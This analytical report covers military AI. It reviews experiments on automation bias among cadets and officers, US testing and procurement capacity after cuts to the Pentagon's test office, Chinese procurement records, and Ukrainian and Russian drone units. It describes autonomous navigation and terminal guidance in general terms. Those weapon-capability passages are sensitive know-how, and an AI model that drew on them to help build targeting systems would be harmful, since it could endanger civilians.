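Kahn and colleagues argue that military education and familiarity with AI probably made the cadets more discerning. West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI and how to make decisions with serious consequences. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Cadets were also more doubtful than the civilians that AI is more accurate than humans.

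Asking how well a system has been tested is sensible, but it could not help participants in this experiment because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of the system's description. In a real military force, asking helps only if the test office honestly tells operators how the system performed.

The cadets also differed from the public before any training. West Point selects its students, and 59 percent of the cadets had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36 percent of the civilians. The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the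 difference.

One of their own results also counts against AI education as the explanation. After adjusting for the other differences, they found that people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. But they tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

Skill at the task itself may be a better explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a program that has supposedly been tested extensively. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and found no effect, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, because a person who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right. If skill is the explanation, teaching operators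 to recognize aircraft may protect them as much as teaching them about AI.

None of the experiments discussed here assigned training at random. West Point could do so by teaching its AI material to a randomly chosen half of an incoming class in the first term and to the other half in the second, and testing everyone between the two terms. Both halves would have passed the same selection process, so a difference in their errors would be good evidence of the teaching's effect.

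### Reluctance to follow AI

Other military experiments have found too little trust in AI, or no effect from its advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was larger when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

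The result is hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each, possibly because participants in an experiment have no superior demanding more targets. The main result also concerns willingness to approve a strike rather than whether the choice was correct. If extra detail makes people more comfortable with AI advice, they could accept bad targets as well as good ones, although according to the abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

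*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets acted as gunners operating a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of a stranger near friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

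The cadets needed help. In one series of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that in the clearer footage cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when he had a rifle, but only 29 percent when he had a camera. They would have shot most of the people with cameras, and accurate labels did not noticeably reduce that error.

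Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets may have ignored the labels because the instructions warned that some could be wrong. If so, a brief warning can lead people to disregard a machine's correct advice as well as its errors. But every participant received the warning, so the experiment cannot show what effect the warning had. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect of the labels.

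### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). These officers may one day decide how to use AI-enabled weapons. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* reports that nearly 100 gave usable answers. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The survey randomly varied features such as the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed.

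On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and average trust fell to 0.47 when they were highest. Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes. They also trusted systems more when US or international rules governed them.

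The following month, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programs. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly if the systems contributed greatly to the mission. Experience may make officers more cautious, but the difference could also be generational.

An officer's stated trust is a weak guide to what that officer will do. Lushenko warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers can approve AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. A survey that found healthy skepticism would therefore provide little evidence of how carefully a force used its weapons.

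### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with AI advice. To test the effect of haste, they set a time limit for half the images. The advice improved the experts' overall performance, but in about 7 percent of cases it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one.

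Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. It also raised reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. This average effect was small. If an expert's first estimate was 40 percent and the AI's was 60, the increase would move the final answer from about 49.6 to 50.8. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which is consistent with skill protecting people from bad advice.

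Rosbach and colleagues studied pathologists rather than soldiers, and a time limit on reading an image is much milder pressure than an incoming missile. They also note that earlier research on time pressure is mixed, with some experiments finding that people in a hurry relied on automation less. The effect of haste probably depends on how hard it is to check the machine's answer. Someone who can see an aircraft's wings may reject bad advice in seconds, while a reviewer with only coordinates and a few minutes per target may have no practical way to check.

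### What the experiments leave out

These studies mostly measure errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Supervisors of autonomous weapons are at least as likely to make errors of omission, in which they fail to step in because the machine has given no warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure omissions. A gunner who always rejected bad advice when prompted for a decision might still fail to stop a weapon that fired without a prompt.

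Repeated use may also change behavior. The cadets made only ten decisions each, in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and the AI was often wrong. A real operator may see correct output for months before the first serious error. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The cadets' low error rate might therefore not last through a long deployment with a reliable weapon.

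Participants were also in no danger and faced no consequences for mistakes, whereas an air-defense crew that rejects a correct warning about an incoming missile may die. Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

Most participants in these experiments decided alone, so the results cannot show how often a weapon's crew catches its members' mistakes. A crew passes information up a chain of command, and on the Vincennes, one operator's mistake about a radio signal shaped what everyone else believed. A junior sailor may notice such an error and say nothing, or speak up and be overruled.

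A force's own rules can cancel out the skill of its operators. Procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, as the Army's effectively did with Patriot crews. Kahn and colleagues point out that a resulting error would come from senior decisions about procedure rather than from the operator's automation bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could randomly assign crews standing orders either to accept the machine's classification or to check it first, then count wrongful shots, missed threats and failures to intervene.

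## Audit, testing and procurement records in the United States and China

Researchers can use budgets, staffing tables and test schedules to measure an organization's capacity before a weapon has its first accident. These records also describe whole institutions, which laboratory experiments on individual operators cannot do. Such records exist for both the United States and China, but the Chinese ones are much sparser.

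### Five measures of capacity

Each of the five measures below could point to trouble before an accident, and each could also mislead.

| Measure | Possible sign of low capacity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon programs per tester | Each tester covers many programs | An office can improve the figure by dropping programs |
| Training money per system bought | Purchases grow much faster than training | Money can pay for courses that teach little |
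| Time from contract to fielding | Very long, or too short to allow for tests | A short time can reflect efficiency or skipped tests |
| Waivers of tests and reviews | Many waivers for the same kind of weapon | Some of the waived steps may never have mattered |
| Trials by ordinary users | Only the contractor's staff ran the trials | Users may have tested in easy conditions |

Time from contract to fielding is especially hard to interpret. Steckler describes three American systems with very different timelines. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract for the LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone flew in combat less than a year later. Northrop Grumman won its contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. The Army's THAAD missile defense system took 16 years, from 1992 to 2008.

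The slow programs were not clearly safer. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the Fire Scout for months, despite six years of development and assessment after its first flight. Although the THAAD program took 16 years, its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused its repeated failures in early tests.

### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were meant to be cheap enough to lose in combat and to offset China's advantage in numbers. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the first two rounds of purchases covered aerial and maritime drones, and that a second phase, announced in September 2024, covered defenses against enemy drones.

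By its August 2025 deadline, the program had apparently fielded only hundreds of systems. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. Steckler reports that most of the delivered drones were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each.

Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause of the shortfall. The program had no budget of its own, because its founders wanted to avoid creating new bureaucracy. It used the services' money, and the services insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of officers from the services chose the drones, and Steckler suggests that some of the officers lacked the necessary technical expertise. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe while another managed its munition.

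Poor technology also contributed. According to Responsible Statecraft, which summarized reporting by The Wall Street Journal, some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. Part of this failure was also organizational, because a capable buyer would have checked that a drone existed before selecting it.

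Replicator came with no new doctrine, so units received the drones without guidance on how to use them. An inspector could have identified this gap before the first delivery. If the program had met its target, thousands of drones would have reached units that had no written procedures for them, so the delay may have prevented accidents. Nobody outside the Pentagon can check this because there is no public accident record for these drones. Members of Congress have also complained that information about the program was hard to get.

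Replicator's defenders say its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. Its success at this is hard to assess without agreed measures. In early 2025, GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) called for the unit that ran Replicator to do more to assess its own progress.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the new command

In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and gave its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, part of US Special Operations Command. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that the White House requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's acting comptroller gave a figure of $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack.

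Congress is unlikely to provide most of this. Most of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, said on November 23 that Congress was out of time for such a bill (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). The Senate's regular defense bill would add $3 billion for DAWG and spread the money across the services (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*). That is less than 6 percent of the request but 13 times DAWG's 2026 budget.

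A 13-fold increase would strain most organizations. The Senate Appropriations Committee noted in the statement accompanying its bill that the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from the previous reconciliation bill almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee also warned that one-time money discourages companies from investing in production. Schools face a similar problem, since they cannot easily hire and prepare instructors with money that may not be renewed.

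A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion included training and maintenance as well as purchases, but the total does not show how much training would accompany each drone. Existing courses suggest there could be little. Steckler reports that Army operators of larger drones spend at least a year in school before flying real missions, while the Army's new course on small attack drones takes three weeks and the Marine Corps' drone courses take two to 15 days. Small drones are simpler, but Ukrainian soldiers told a reporter that their pilots need about three months to become minimally effective.

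The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to provide the permanent organization that Replicator lacked. It would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate service. Each service would set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The idea has support in Congress. A Senate draft of the annual defense bill had already called for a robot-warfare command in June, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

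Until the command exists, the Project Agincourt team is testing ways to connect operators with engineers and to move spending decisions closer to frontline units. The services are also introducing new job specialties in autonomous systems. Vincent reported that Hegseth described the aim as a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", which is close to the definition of organizational capacity. If operators get more influence over design, the command will also address Ding's main complaint about acquisition.

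These are still plans. According to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026), the money to start the command was also supposed to come from reconciliation. If the command is late, the drones may still arrive on schedule, because the Senate bill would send DAWG's money through the services. Units would then receive drones without doctrine, as some did under Replicator.

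### The January 2026 AI strategy and the AI workforce

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law, including those for testing, contracting and hiring. It also told the military to adopt the most advanced commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry welcome removing outdated rules but argue that the Pentagon cannot evaluate such models that quickly. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, but much of the pair's evidence consists of deadlines that anyone can check.

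The Pentagon missed the strategy's July deadline for first demonstrations of priority projects. Congress had also authorized a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate it and a committee to assign responsibility for it, but the Pentagon set up none of the three by their deadlines. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began developing clearer test procedures in the spring, then lost staff to a resignation program and a return-to-office order.

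Certifying that software is secure enough for a military network can take 12 to 18 months, and no Pentagon decision-maker in a mid-2026 survey reported a time under six months. A model could spend a year in security certification without anyone measuring how often it misidentifies a tank. Kane and Chaudhry sensibly propose provisional security approval with continuous monitoring, combined with an independent accuracy test that no board can waive.

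Earlier audits had found more basic gaps. In June 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions* that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, although some of the military services were writing their own. That December, GAO found in *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* that the Pentagon had not formally defined its AI workforce and so could not identify everyone in it. Without that definition, nobody can calculate how many trained people the department has per AI system.

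These are signs of low capacity, but they are weak evidence of how likely an accident is. A missing guide for buyers may matter a great deal for an autonomous drone and hardly at all for a program that sorts invoices. The number of waivers from the Barrier Removal Board would be more informative if the Pentagon published it with the name of each weapon and the test skipped.

### The cuts to the operational test office

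The Pentagon's operational test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the military services' tests of new weapons and reports the results to Congress. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to eliminate duties not required by law and cut its civilian staff to 30. He projected savings of $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows how the cuts fell. The totals below are the sums of its figures for each area.

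| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Reports of the size of the cut differ because they use different starting and ending points. Military Times (2026) gives the original number of positions as 126, which may include some that GAO's breakdown leaves out. The reduction to 45 is a cut of 49 percent from GAO's starting figure, or 64 percent from 126. The office also lost contractor support.

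The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and in other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. This makes the ratio of programs to staff misleading:

- Before the cuts: 265 ÷ 89 = 3.0 programs per position
- January 2026: 173 ÷ 45 = 3.8 programs per position
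- January 2026, if the list had not shrunk: 265 ÷ 45 = 5.9 programs per position

The number of programs per staff member grew by less than a third, but it would nearly have doubled if the office had not cut programs from its oversight list. The ratio excludes those programs, which the office no longer oversees. It is also an average, and staff losses varied widely by area. Cyber assessment lost one position out of ten, while land warfare lost 14 out of 19.

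Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in areas they did not know well, and that this raised the risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops. They had an interest in restoring their colleagues' jobs, but GAO also found practical problems, such as a halt in work on a support contract that disrupted access to test data for about two months. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during Trump's first term, had told USNI News that 30 people would not be enough. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing.

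Autonomous weapons are particularly likely to escape this oversight if the Pentagon buys them through its middle tier of acquisition, a fast route meant to take no more than five years. In February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on that route. Its staff feared that the services would use the route to avoid tests that the law requires for larger programs. The Pentagon has been using the route more, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

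Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. A year is a short time for such a case to appear, since many weapons that were in testing when the cuts began have not yet been used much.

It is also becoming harder for outsiders to look for one. The office removed its past annual reports from its website in 2026. As recently as mid-May, the site had listed every report since 2000, according to the watchdog group POGO, which has preserved copies. A group of lawmakers objected in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Pentagon cited operational security. Adversaries could learn something from a list of a weapon's faults, but the reports were written to be unclassified. Without the reports, researchers cannot compare test results with later accidents.

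### The drone-boat tests of 2025

In the summer of 2025, the U.S. Navy had two accidents while testing autonomous boats. In one, off California, a boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat ran into it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, according to The Independent. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the two boats. A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment.

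A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both events involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, according to the Reuters report published in Dawn. The explanation rests on one anonymous source, but it is plausible because mistakes are common when one company's software has to control another company's machine. More operator training would not have fixed the communication problem, but a crew with a practiced towing routine might have made sure the engine was off.

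The towing accident was also one of the few publicly reported losses of control involving an autonomous military vehicle, although the boat was not attacking anything.

These events are weak evidence of low capacity, because a test is the best place for such faults to appear. A navy that tested its boats harder would have more accidents in trials and probably fewer in combat. A better measure would be whether the Navy learned from these events. An auditor could check how long the Navy took to correct the software and whether crews repeated the same trials before the boats joined the fleet.

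The cuts to the Pentagon's test office also cannot explain the accidents, because the collision came within about two months of Hegseth's order and the Navy had already chosen the boats.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler illustrates his eight barriers to military AI mainly with autonomous drones. The effects on accidents in the last column are inferences from his examples.

| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Likely effect on accidents of removing the barrier |
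|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object recognition that fits on a drone performs about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Fewer errors per mission |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Fewer, if leaders also listen to complaints |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed one Switchblade purchase | Depends on which steps disappear |
| Political obstacles | Congress blocked the retirement of an aging drone | Little direct effect |
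| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and minerals | More accidents in total, because there are more drones |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout spent six years in development and assessment after its first flight | More, unless better tests replace the old ones |
| Integration | Replicator's drones came without doctrine | Fewer |
| Human oversight | Permission to fire could take an hour in Afghanistan | More mistaken attacks |

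Culture, bureaucracy and integration correspond most closely to organizational capacity. Steckler's best evidence on them comes from the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, in which he took part. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. The pilots were already too busy to give it much attention. Some units deployed without their Shadows. The Army still continued the project for about a decade, until 2025, and Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

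He blames a culture that rewards officers for reporting success and gives junior leaders few ways to object. The same habits would be dangerous with an autonomous weapon, because crews who learn not to report that a drone is useless may also not report that it sometimes picks the wrong target. In this case, though, the crews stopped using the drone. Similarly, in 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis postponed an AI-based software update because he was unsure how it would behave in combat. In both cases poor preparation led to less use and therefore less exposure to accidents.

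Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernize testing and oversight rather than remove them. He would match the amount of testing to the weapon, so that soldiers could try a cheap, narrow-purpose drone in the field and discard it if it fails, while a system capable of complex missions would get much more examination. He wants the Pentagon to hire specialists to attack its own systems by fooling sensors or corrupting training data, and to expand simulators and ranges where units can crash drones while learning. He also recommends anonymous channels for reporting faulty equipment, like the Navy's Anymouse program in the 1950s.

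This is a reasonable compromise, but price is an imperfect guide to danger. A $1,000 drone that chooses its own targets could kill as many bystanders as an expensive one with the same warhead. Steckler bases his lighter standard on semi-autonomous drones with human pilots and recognizes that it may not suit fully autonomous ones. The amount of testing should therefore depend on a weapon's autonomy and destructive power as well as its cost.

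### The argument that delay costs lives

Pentagon reformers reply that a cautious acquisition process also harms people, whom accident statistics do not count. In November 2025 Hegseth said the department intended "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". On this view, soldiers are safer getting a flawed weapon now than waiting for a perfect one that arrives after the war.

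The delay in supplying the armored trucks known as MRAPs is good evidence for the reformers. Marines in Iraq urgently requested them in February 2005, when roadside bombs were killing many troops in lighter vehicles. The Pentagon did not make them its top priority until 2007. Steckler, who defends testing, writes that delays of several years led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines.

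Fielding the same trucks quickly also carried risks. They were tall and heavy, and a Marine Corps report in June 2008 listed 66 accidents over about seven months, nearly 40 of them rollovers. Some soldiers drowned when their trucks rolled into canals. Buying the trucks quickly was almost certainly still right, because they prevented far more deaths than they caused. But earlier driver training might have prevented some of the rollovers without delaying deliveries.

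Whether to wait for a test depends on how many lives the weapon would save in the meantime. Suppose a new drone would save five soldiers a month and a full test takes four months, so 20 soldiers would die because of the delay. Suppose also that the drone has a 30 percent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 50 people, and that the test would find the fault half the time. On average the test would prevent 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 = 7.5 deaths, so the force should field the drone immediately. In peacetime the drone would save nobody during those four months, and the test would be worth doing. Reformers can answer that weapons already in the field may deter a war, but this benefit is much harder to estimate than deaths from roadside bombs.

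The argument for speed also assumes that testing causes much of the delay. GAO agrees with the reformers that the old system worked badly. Its *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) reports that since 1990 the Pentagon's costliest programs have wasted billions of dollars and often failed to deliver a usable weapon. But GAO's July assessment found that some fast-track programs were late because they had started with immature technology. Cutting the final tests would not have made that technology mature sooner, and earlier testing might have stopped the Pentagon from choosing it.

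Steckler adds several cases in which haste harmed the people it was supposed to help. The military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often failed in marines' hands. In the Second World War, the military also rushed the B-29 bomber and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to the enemy. His cases and the MRAP are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often speed saves lives on balance.

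### What Chinese military tenders show

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its equipment requests and contract awards. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The main uses included intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles.

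A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Most of the organizations that had won at least two were companies and other suppliers outside the traditional state defense industry. China has thus brought in new suppliers, as American reformers want the United States to do. Whether this makes accidents less likely is unclear, because a new supplier may write better software but know less about how soldiers will use it.

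These studies show much more about what the PLA wants to buy than about how well it can use what it buys. A tender for a drone does not show whether the drone arrived, passed a test or reached a trained crew, and the most sensitive purchases are probably secret. Procurement records may also be unreliable because a supplier can bribe an inspector to approve a faulty weapon. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department publicly asked for tips about corruption in purchases going back to 2017.

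Researchers could estimate capacity better from the same records by counting the simulators, instructor courses, spare parts and independent tests that accompany each autonomous vehicle requested. A fall in these numbers per vehicle would suggest that purchases were outpacing preparation. This evidence would still be uncertain, since a Chinese unit may train at its own schools without publishing a contract.

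### What Chinese officers write about training, data and trust

Chinese officers and defense researchers openly discuss some of their military's weaknesses. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles published between 2017 and 2022. The writers worried that the PLA lacked good military data and the sensors and networks to collect and share it. They also worried about testing, enemies deceiving AI systems, and whether commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they could not follow.

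Some of these problems may be worse in China than in the United States. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own to train or check algorithms. However, the American military's long experience has not solved the problem. Steckler quotes the manager of an Army AI project as saying in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabeled.

Criticism of training goes back further. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Dennis Blasko, a retired American Army officer who studies the PLA, described official slogans including the "five incapables", according to which some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. An officer who cannot handle the unexpected would be a poor supervisor for an autonomous weapon, because its mistakes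 are often surprising.

But such writing is a poor basis for comparing the two countries. Chinese leaders use self-criticism to push reforms through, and a researcher who describes a problem may want funding to solve it. American officers publish similar complaints about their own forces. A military that discusses its faults may also correct them sooner than one that does not. The articles Bresnick studied end in 2022, and since 2023 China's main academic database has restricted access from abroad, so outsiders may find it harder to learn whether the problems persist.

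China also publishes nothing comparable to the American Class A mishap rate, and outsiders learn about accidents haphazardly. In 2003 state media announced that all 70 people aboard a submarine had died, and the government dismissed senior naval officers. In 2024 American officials said that a new Chinese submarine had sunk beside a pier in Wuhan, but Beijing did not confirm this. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship near the Philippines, and this became known because the Philippine coast guard filmed it.

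Satellite images can show cranes around a sunken submarine, but they would probably not reveal that a drone had crashed on a training range or attacked the wrong target in an exercise. The lack of reported Chinese accidents with autonomous weapons is therefore almost no evidence of safety or of danger. Chinese tenders and journals may help estimate capacity, but without accident records nobody can test whether those estimates predict accidents.

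### Whether any of these records has predicted accidents

Nobody has yet shown that any of the five measures predicts a higher accident rate with autonomous weapons. Individual warnings have come true, such as GAO's criticism of the American targeting database six years before the Minab strike, but to show that warnings predict accidents, researchers would also have to count those that no disaster followed. The longest series of staffing figures covers Air Force drone crews, whose accident rates fell even as shortages grew.

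The cuts to the test office offer a better opportunity to study whether test staff help catch serious faults before fielding, because the cuts were sudden and uneven. Land warfare lost about three-quarters of its positions, while cyber assessment lost a tenth. If test staff do help, serious faults discovered after fielding should increase more among land weapons than among cyber systems over the next several years. Researchers would need to compare each area with its own earlier record, because land weapons and cyber systems fail in different ways.

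Comparing the 15 fast-track programs that the office oversees with the roughly 95 that it does not would be less informative. The office may have picked the riskiest programs, which would make oversight look harmful. Fifteen programs are also too few. Suppose oversight makes no difference and a fifth of all programs have a serious accident within five years. On average, three of the overseen programs would have one, but about 40 percent of the time two or fewer would, by chance, and oversight would seem to have worked. Comparing minor faults and near misses would be more informative if both groups recorded them equally well.

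## Drone units in the Russia–Ukraine war

Ukraine and Russia have fielded millions of drones, often without the long trials, written doctrine and formal courses that peacetime forces count as capacity. Their war is a hard test of the claim that a force's capacity limits how safely it can use drones. If a force needs these to use drones safely, both armies should have had many accidents. They may have, but neither publishes the figures needed to check.

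### How the two armies organized their drone units

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft flown by a pilot whose goggles show the view from the drone's camera. These figures come from *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* by Molloy, who interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Ukraine's forces once had no formal specialty for drone operators. They have since created specialties for particular types of drone, and the world's first separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces.

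Ukrainian brigades have their own drone companies, so the new drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, does not control every drone unit. According to the Polish research center OSW, Robert Brovdi took command of the branch in July 2025 with orders to build a single electronic system for planning, coordinating and reporting on all drone operations.

Units can also influence what they receive. Brave1, a government platform that supports defense start-ups, runs an online market where units order equipment from manufacturers. The units pay partly with points earned by submitting video of confirmed hits.

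Manufacturers also learn directly from users. The American company Skydio had built one of its drones to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern, and Russian jamming defeated it. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and used what they learned to develop a model that resists jamming, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Radio frequencies also changed quickly, with Molloy reporting that FPV drones mainly used 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023 but had spread across a range of about 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025.

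Before 2022, Ukraine usually took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. Steckler reports that the process can now take as little as two weeks. Some testing happens in combat. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) reported that a drone brigade and the manufacturer Tencore had tested an AI navigation system for ground robots on a combat mission.

Senior Ukrainian leaders initially resisted FPV drones and, later, drones controlled through fiber-optic cable, because both seemed crude. Brovdi complained that the state kept buying outdated drones that reached pilots but did not increase the number of targets hit, according to Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*.

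Russia centralized part of its effort in Rubikon, a Defense Ministry center that combines combat units with training and the development of new equipment. Its units hunt Ukrainian drone operators and jammers, according to the London think tank RUSI. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) lists training, technology and partnerships as the three main drivers of Russia's progress. Because Rubikon both fights and trains, it can change its lessons without waiting for a new manual. Two quite different arrangements have supported drone adoption on a huge scale.

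### How much autonomy is in use

Most autonomy in use by late 2026 covers single tasks within a mission. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called it "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

Ukraine's long-range attack drones can navigate without GPS. An onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing camera images with stored satellite images and terrain data. The drones use this method to fly around Russian air defenses on routes that may have more than 1,000 waypoints.

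Some FPV drones also automate final guidance, the last part of the flight to the target. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone toward it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has chosen the target, the Pentagon's directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. With one widely used system, the pilot can still adjust the drone's path slightly while the link works. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot stop the attack, even after recognizing the target as a friendly truck.

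Swarming, in which drones coordinate an attack among themselves, remains limited. Rozouvan's *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* quotes Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, head of electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, as saying in July 2026 that swarming software existed but was "not combat proven yet". Russia's V2U drones may be capable of basic swarming. IISS (2026), a London research institute, describes an incident in which several reportedly circled together before attacking. Their wings had bright markings, perhaps to help the drones track one another.

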